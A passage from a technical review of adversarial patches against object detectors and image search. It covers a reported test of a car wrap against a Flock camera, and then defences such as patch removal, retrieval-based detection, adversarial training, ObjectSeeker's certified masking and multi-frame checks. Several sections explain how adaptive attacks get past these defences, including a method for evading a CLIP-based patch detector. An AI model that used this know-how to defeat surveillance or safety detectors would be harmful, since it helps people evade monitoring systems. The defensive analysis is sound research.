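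In August 2026, Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said afterwards. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) reported that the camera recorded the Yaris but apparently did not classify it as a car. It also noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

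The video made the result look weaker. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes three stages:

| State of the car | Result, as Carscoops describes it |
|---|---|
| No wrap | The camera was more than 90% confident that it was seeing a vehicle |
| Pattern on the body | The camera still detected the car, at some moments as if the pattern had no effect |
| Pattern on the body and the windows | The camera did not trigger |

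It is unclear whether the video shows the drive at Def Con or a separate session. The accounts also describe success differently. According to the August account, the camera recorded the car without classifying it, while in the September account success meant that the camera took no picture.

Swearingen says that a Flock camera does not save a picture if its confidence is below 75%. If that is right, the wrap only had to lower the score by about a sixth, from 90% to just under 75%. This is much easier than getting below the 50% threshold used in many academic tests. Du and colleagues' least successful roof patch lowered the white car's average score by a quarter. The same reduction would take a score of 90% to about 67%, which is below 75% but well above 50%. However, Flock's confidence value may not correspond to YOLOv3's objectness score, and the 75% figure comes from Swearingen, not Flock.

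The most important missing control is a plain wrap over the body and windows. Windows help make a car recognizable, so covering them may lower the camera's confidence whatever the pattern. Carscoops does not mention such a control or give the number of passes, the distance or the speed. Neither of its two articles includes a response from Flock to the test.

The video still adds to the few tests on commercial products, such as those by Brown and colleagues and by Leonenkova and colleagues. In it, a commercial vehicle camera failed to trigger, but only after the team had covered the windows, a step Carscoops considers wildly impractical.

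As with patterns on clothes, such a wrap could also make the car easier to track once a camera has detected it. Flock says its system can identify vehicles by details such as colour, body style and decals, as well as by number plate.

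## Defending detectors and image search

A defender can remove the patch before the image reaches the detector, train the detector to tolerate patches, limit any one region's influence on the output, or check the output against other frames and sensors. Most published defences protect detectors, and far fewer protect image search.

The hardest test for a defence is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises the patch against both it and the detector. If a step of the defence has no usable gradient, the attacker can approximate the gradient, for example by calculating it as if the step had left the image unchanged. A defence that survives one adaptive attack may still fail against a stronger one.

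### Finding and removing the patch

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, look for regions with unusually strong contrast. Their method, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), works as follows:

1. convert the image to greyscale and divide it into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels;
2. measure the contrast within each block;
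3. repeat this at half and a quarter of the resolution to find coarser patterns;
4. blur every region whose contrast, averaged with that of its neighbours, exceeds a threshold;
5. run the detector on the original image and on three blurred versions, and merge the boxes.

If a block has brightness values a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, its contrast is

√(h² + v² + g²), with h = (b + d − a − c)/2, v = (c + d − a − b)/2 and g = (a + d − b − c)/2.

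A block that is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right has a contrast of 1, far above the blurring threshold of 0.17. A block that changes from 0.50 to 0.55 has a contrast of 0.05, so it isn't blurred.

ASD did not reduce accuracy on clean pictures of people: AP was 96.3% with it and 96.2% without. When the patch was made without knowledge of the defence, AP was 83.8%. Zhang and colleagues then limited the patch to brightness values between 0.415 and 0.585, so that its contrast could not exceed the threshold. This lowered AP to 58.8%.

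Other methods look for different signs of a patch. LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, Jedi removes areas with a very irregular mix of pixel values, and NAPGuard uses a second detector trained to recognise patches. *Segment and Complete* (2021) trains a network to mark a patch's pixels, extends the marked area to a complete shape and removes it.

The table compares these methods on the detector Faster R-CNN. The results for ordinary patches come from *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), in which Zheng, Sun and colleagues tested 11 defences against 13 attacks. The other columns come from Zhang and colleagues, who adapted the attack to each defence. All values are AP for people, in per cent.

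| Defence | No attack | Ordinary patches | Adapted patch, flat | Adapted patch, on a T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 46.4 | 37.0 | 8.9 |
| LGS | 95.9 | 80.6 | 24.8 | 3.5 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 85.8 | 47.0 | 10.9 |
| *Segment and Complete* | 96.2 | 65.8 | 57.7 | 35.5 |
| Jedi | 92.7 | 68.1 | 64.4 | 27.4 |
| ASD | 96.3 | – | 58.8 | 60.2 |

The two studies used different patches, so small differences between their results mean little. The difference for NAPGuard is large, though. It raised AP by 39 points against ordinary patches but by only 10 against the adapted flat patch. LGS did worse than no defence once the attacker adapted, although Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild it from its published description.

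*Segment and Complete* reports strong results under adaptive attacks, although Zheng and colleagues found the defence easy to bypass. It keeps much of its effect in the table, but the attack used there calculated gradients as if the defence left the image unchanged. The attacker can't use those gradients to learn how to hide the patch from the defence, so the test may overstate the protection.

Jedi's result may also be too favourable. *SpaNN* (2025), a study of another patch detection method, optimised patches to attack only that method. The same patches reduced Jedi's ability to spot attacks by much more than Jedi's own paper had reported for attackers who knew the defence.

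In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the PAD defence largely withstood adaptive attacks. They attribute this to the large segmentation model it uses, which makes gradient-based optimisation difficult. This might not stop attacks that don't use gradients, such as PatchBandit. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, and when used with a real camera, it often misidentified people as patches and removed them from the image.

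*DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model to find and neutralise patches. Its mAP stayed above 90% under one adaptive attack and above 84% under another that used natural-looking patches. As the attack put more weight on evading the defence, *DisPatch* found fewer of the adversarial regions, but overall detection remained stable.

Finding patches accurately does not guarantee good protection. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, NAPGuard located patches most precisely, but NutNet lowered the attack success rate more. A test of a defence therefore has to measure whether the detector again finds the objects that the patches hid.

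Some defences also do poorly against unfamiliar patches. Against the natural-looking patches of Hu and colleagues, *Segment and Complete* left AP at 73.5%, the same as with no defence, while NutNet raised it to 80.5%. Zheng and colleagues also retrained some defences on a more varied collection of patches and tested them on AdvCloak, a type not in that collection. Retraining raised AP from 4.2% to 71.3% with *Segment and Complete*, but only from 18.3% to 22.4% with Ad-YOLO, which learns to detect patches as an extra class of object.

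### Comparing regions with a store of known patches

Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Lag, RAG*, avoid retraining by keeping examples of known attacks on file. Their store holds 3,500 pairs of patches and images. The method checks a new image in four steps:

1. divide the image into a grid and compute an embedding for each cell with an encoder such as CLIP;
2. select cells whose cosine similarity to a stored example is at least 0.77;
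3. retrieve the most similar stored patches and attacked images;
4. show these examples and the new image to a vision-language model, and ask whether the image contains an adversarial patch.

A defender can extend the store at any time. But the method outputs only yes or no, so it does not recover an object that the patch has hidden.

With Google's Gemini 2.0 as the vision-language model, the answer was correct for 98% of 400 test images, half of which were clean. There were eight errors, so the false alarm rate on clean images was at most 4%. Each image took 2.25 seconds.

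Kazoom and colleagues also used APRICOT, a collection of 873 photographs of printed patches in real scenes. Gemini's accuracy was 94% to 98% with four retrieved examples and 56% to 63% with none. Every APRICOT photograph contains a patch, so a system that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The figures measure the share of patches the method caught, but not how often it would raise a false alarm.

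Kazoom and colleagues do not report separate results for patches missing from the store. The accuracy without examples roughly indicates what to expect if the store contains nothing useful, though examples of other patches might still help. They acknowledge that the method needs a representative store and can fail when a patch blends into a noisy background.

They didn't test an adaptive attack either. An attacker who knew the encoder could add a loss term that keeps the patch's embedding away from known examples. If the similarity stayed below 0.77, the method would not select that part of the image for comparison. With a public encoder such as CLIP, the attacker could calculate the gradients without access to the defender's system, using published patches in place of the defender's stored examples.

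### Training on patched images

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data and keeps the correct answers unchanged. In their 2026 study of YOLOv10, Bayer and colleagues repeated the following cycle several times:

1. optimise a patch against the current detector;
2. retrain the detector on COCO, with a 25% chance that each person carries the patch at a random position;
3. optimise a new patch against the retrained detector.

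The training has little effect if too few people in the training images are patched, but if too many are, the detector may learn to treat the patch as a sign of a person and report people who are not there.

Retraining barely changed AP for people on clean images, which was 0.59 before and 0.58 or 0.59 afterwards. All the retrained detectors resisted the original patch better than the ordinary detector did, but new patches still worked. When each round used a single new patch, AP was about 0.52 with harmless grey patches and on average 0.10 lower under attack. Only about half the people in the test carried a patch, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

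Training on three new patches per round helped, but detectors trained only on the latest patches became more vulnerable to those from the previous round. Keeping all earlier patches in the training data solved this. Even then, training on patches restored only part of the lost performance, and Bayer and colleagues conclude that it is not enough on its own.

Another form of adversarial training uses faint changes to the whole image. Zhang and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN trained this way, both alone and with ASD. The table gives AP (%) for detecting people under adaptive attacks.

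| Defence | Faint change to the whole image | Flat patch | Patch on a T-shirt | Pattern covering the clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 37.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 |
| Training on faint changes | 93.3 | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 |
| ASD | 18.5 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 |
| Both | 93.2 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 |

Training on faint changes almost eliminated the attack it was designed for, but barely helped against the patch on a T-shirt. It did complement ASD by making the detector less vulnerable to the low-contrast patches that ASD misses. Patches with enough contrast to fool the trained detector are easier for ASD to find. The combination left AP on clean pictures of people unchanged, but lowered mAP on COCO, averaged over several IoU thresholds, from 0.374 to 0.349. Zhang and colleagues designed the attacks on their own defence, so an independent attempt might find a weakness they missed.

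They also tested video frames of people in printed adversarial clothes made for the undefended Faster R-CNN. After training on faint changes, AP rose from 0.2% to 99% for one kind of clothes and from 5.9% to 100% for the other. This is encouraging for a defender whose opponent does not know the system. But the study had no control detector retrained in the ordinary way, and the patterns might have failed on that too.

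### Limiting the influence of one region

A defence called APE clips extreme values inside the network so that no region can contribute more than a set amount. In Zhang and colleagues' adaptive tests on the standard Faster R-CNN, APE raised average precision (AP) from 37.0% to 48.0% against the flat patch and from 8.9% to 25.4% against the patch on a T-shirt. AP on clean images stayed at 96.2%.

Clipping comes with no guarantee. A certified defence, by contrast, comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can defeat it for a given object, whatever its pattern and however much the attacker knows. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, achieve this by hiding large parts of the image in turn:

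1. draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image;
2. for each line, hide everything on one side and run the detector, then do the same for the other side;
3. run the detector on the full image as well;
4. discard boxes from the masked images that mostly lie inside a box from the full image;
5. merge the remaining boxes and add them to the result.

To see why this exposes a patch, suppose an image has eight columns, with vertical lines after columns 2, 4 and 6. A person fills columns 3 to 6, and a patch covers column 3. The detector misses the person whenever the patch is visible, but otherwise detects the person if at least half of them is visible.

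| Hidden columns | Patch visible | Visible columns of the person | Detector's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 3 to 6 | Nothing |
| 1 to 2 | Yes | 3 to 6 | Nothing |
| 1 to 4 | No | 5 to 6 | Person |
| 1 to 6 | No | None | Nothing |
| 3 to 8 | No | None | Nothing |
| 5 to 8 | Yes | 3 to 4 | Nothing |
| 7 to 8 | Yes | 3 to 6 | Nothing |

Hiding columns 1 to 4 removes the patch and leaves enough of the person to detect. ObjectSeeker keeps the resulting box because the full image produced no box there. Without a patch, the full image would produce a box around the whole person, and ObjectSeeker would discard the smaller box from the masked image as a duplicate.

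An attacker who knows this could try to create a decoy box in the full image so that ObjectSeeker discards the useful box. By default, the decoy must cover more than 60% of the useful box. In the example, the useful box covers half of the person, so the decoy would have to cover more than 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the person. ObjectSeeker would then output the decoy, which still shows that someone is there.

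If the patch covered columns 4 and 5, no vertical mask in the example could hide all of it and leave any of the person visible. More lines, or horizontal ones, might solve this.

For a certified object, ObjectSeeker guarantees at least one box of the right class that overlaps the object. In the main results, any overlap counts. The guarantee covers one square patch of up to 1% of the image, such as 64 × 64 pixels in a 640 × 640 image, but not patches that create false objects.

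The table shows the percentage of all objects that have this guarantee. "Far" means the gap between patch and object exceeds 10% of the image's width and height, and "on" means the patch overlaps the object's box.

| Dataset and detector | Clean AP without and with ObjectSeeker | Far | Near | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, YOLOR | 94.3 and 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| Pascal VOC, Swin | 93.9 and 92.6 | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
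| COCO, YOLOR | 70.3 and 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| COCO, Swin | 69.6 and 68.9 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |

Xiang and colleagues set the detectors to find 80% of the objects on Pascal VOC and 60% on COCO without an attack, so the guaranteed shares could not exceed those values. The last column applies to an attacker who can put the patch anywhere, including on the object, and there the guarantee covers less than a quarter of the objects. Some objects are so small that the patch can hide them completely, and no detector could find them then. The other objects without a guarantee are not necessarily vulnerable.

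ObjectSeeker runs the detector on 120 masked images as well as the original. With eight graphics cards and other optimisations, Xiang and colleagues reduced the time to 40 milliseconds per Pascal VOC image. Defending against two patches requires masks for every combination. In a test on 200 images with two patches of 0.5% each, the guarantee covered only 5.1% of objects when patches could lie on them.

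Defences without a proof can do better than certified ones against a particular attack. Under one attack on YOLOv3, Zheng and colleagues measured an AP of 69.2% with ObjectSeeker, which is certified, 86.6% with PAD and 87.4% with NutNet. A stronger patch might still defeat PAD or NutNet, whereas an object certified by ObjectSeeker remains protected against every patch within the stated limits.

### Checking other frames and sensors

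None of the 11 defences in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark uses other frames or sensors. A simple check on video could work as follows:

1. track each detected person and predict where they will appear in the next frame;
2. if the detector finds nobody there, check whether the person could have left the picture or gone behind something;
3. if not, keep the track for a few seconds and alert the operator.

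A system that runs a detector on video could track people between frames and raise an alert when someone disappears without an explanation, such as walking behind a pillar or through a doorway. This check could catch a patch that works only in some frames. However, an attacker who knew about it could put on an effective patch before entering the scene, so that tracking never began. The check could also cause false alerts whenever the system overlooks a pillar or a doorway, and it would not change the detector's accuracy on single images.

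Adding a second sensor, such as a thermal camera, makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. A thermal camera might still reveal a person whose printed pattern hides them from a visible-light detector, because a pattern in ordinary ink may not appear in a heat image. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* describes clothes designed to defeat detectors that use both visible and thermal images.

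### Protecting image search

No published study seems to have tested a defence against optimised patches on image retrieval. The closest work is in face recognition, where *RADAP* (2023) proposes a patch defence. Studies on re-identification have mostly dealt with faint changes to the whole image.

*Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (2019) is an early attempt at adversarial training for re-ID. In *A Person Re-identification Data Augmentation Method with Adversarial Defense Effect* (2021), Gong, Zeng and colleagues replaced parts of the training pictures with greyscale versions and combined colour, greyscale and sketch images. Accuracy under an existing attack rose from 0.2% to 93.3%. That attack predates the defence, so the result does not show how well the network would resist an attack adapted to the defence.

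Another option is to check whether a query's results are consistent with each other. MEAAD, described by Nguyen and colleagues, does this with several re-ID networks. Networks that agree on a clean query may return different people for an altered one, and that disagreement is a warning sign. MEAAD's developers tested it only on digital attacks. Newer attacks can still get past some simpler defences. The faint noise used by Bian and colleagues remained effective against adversarially trained re-ID networks, JPEG compression and random changes to the input, with a mean drop rate of 61.1%.

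For general image search, *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* retrains CLIP's image encoder. If φ₀ is the original encoder, φ the new one and δ a faint change to the image x, one of its training methods solves

min over φ of max over δ of ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²,

with no pixel changed by more than 4 of the 255 brightness steps. The method first looks for the change that moves the embedding furthest. It then adjusts the encoder so that the altered image gets nearly the same embedding as the original encoder gave the clean one.

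The study used retrieval to recognise unsafe images by comparing them with known examples. When an attacker changed each pixel by up to 8 steps to make unsafe images look safe to the system, accuracy was 75% with the retrained CLIP and below 40% with the competing models. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed above 90%, close to that of ordinary CLIP. In a separate test, one version's agreement with human judgements of similarity rose from 85.1% to 91.1%.

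These results are weak evidence about robustness to patches, which can change pixels by all 255 steps. Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained detector had an AP of 93% under a faint change but 10% under a patch on a T-shirt. A retrained CLIP encoder might do better or worse than this detector, so it needs its own patch tests.

Part-based embeddings could limit a patch's effect more directly, and AP-GAN's patch did less damage to the part-based network MGN than to ResNet50. Suppose a system scores six horizontal strips of a person separately, from 0 to 1, and averages the scores. The right person scores 0.8 in every strip and the nearest stranger 0.5. In the worst case, a patch on one strip changes that strip's scores to 0 for the right person and 1 for the stranger. The averages become 0.67 and 0.58, so the right person still ranks first. If the patch affects two strips, the averages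 become 0.53 and 0.67, and the stranger ranks first.

This protection works only if each score depends on its own strip alone. Many networks cut the strips from feature maps that already combine information from a wider area, so the patch can affect neighbouring strips. Strips also do not protect against changes that reach all of them. *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports that faint whole-image perturbations made part-based re-ID systems fail too.

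A retrieval system could also cap each region's contribution during pooling. In the earlier example, a channel had responses of 1, 2, 1 and 2, and a patch raised the last one to 10. If the system capped every response at 3, maximum pooling would return 3 instead of 10. Median pooling would return 1.5 with or without the patch, even without a cap. But both methods can also discard useful evidence. If a small carving on a building produces responses of 0, 0, 0 and 8, the cap reduces the maximum to 3, and the median is 0.

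An attacker who knows the cap can stay below it and alter many channels slightly. APE's results on detectors suggest how well clipping might protect against attacks. APE raised AP by 11 points against the adapted flat patch, but by less than one point against patterns covering the clothes.
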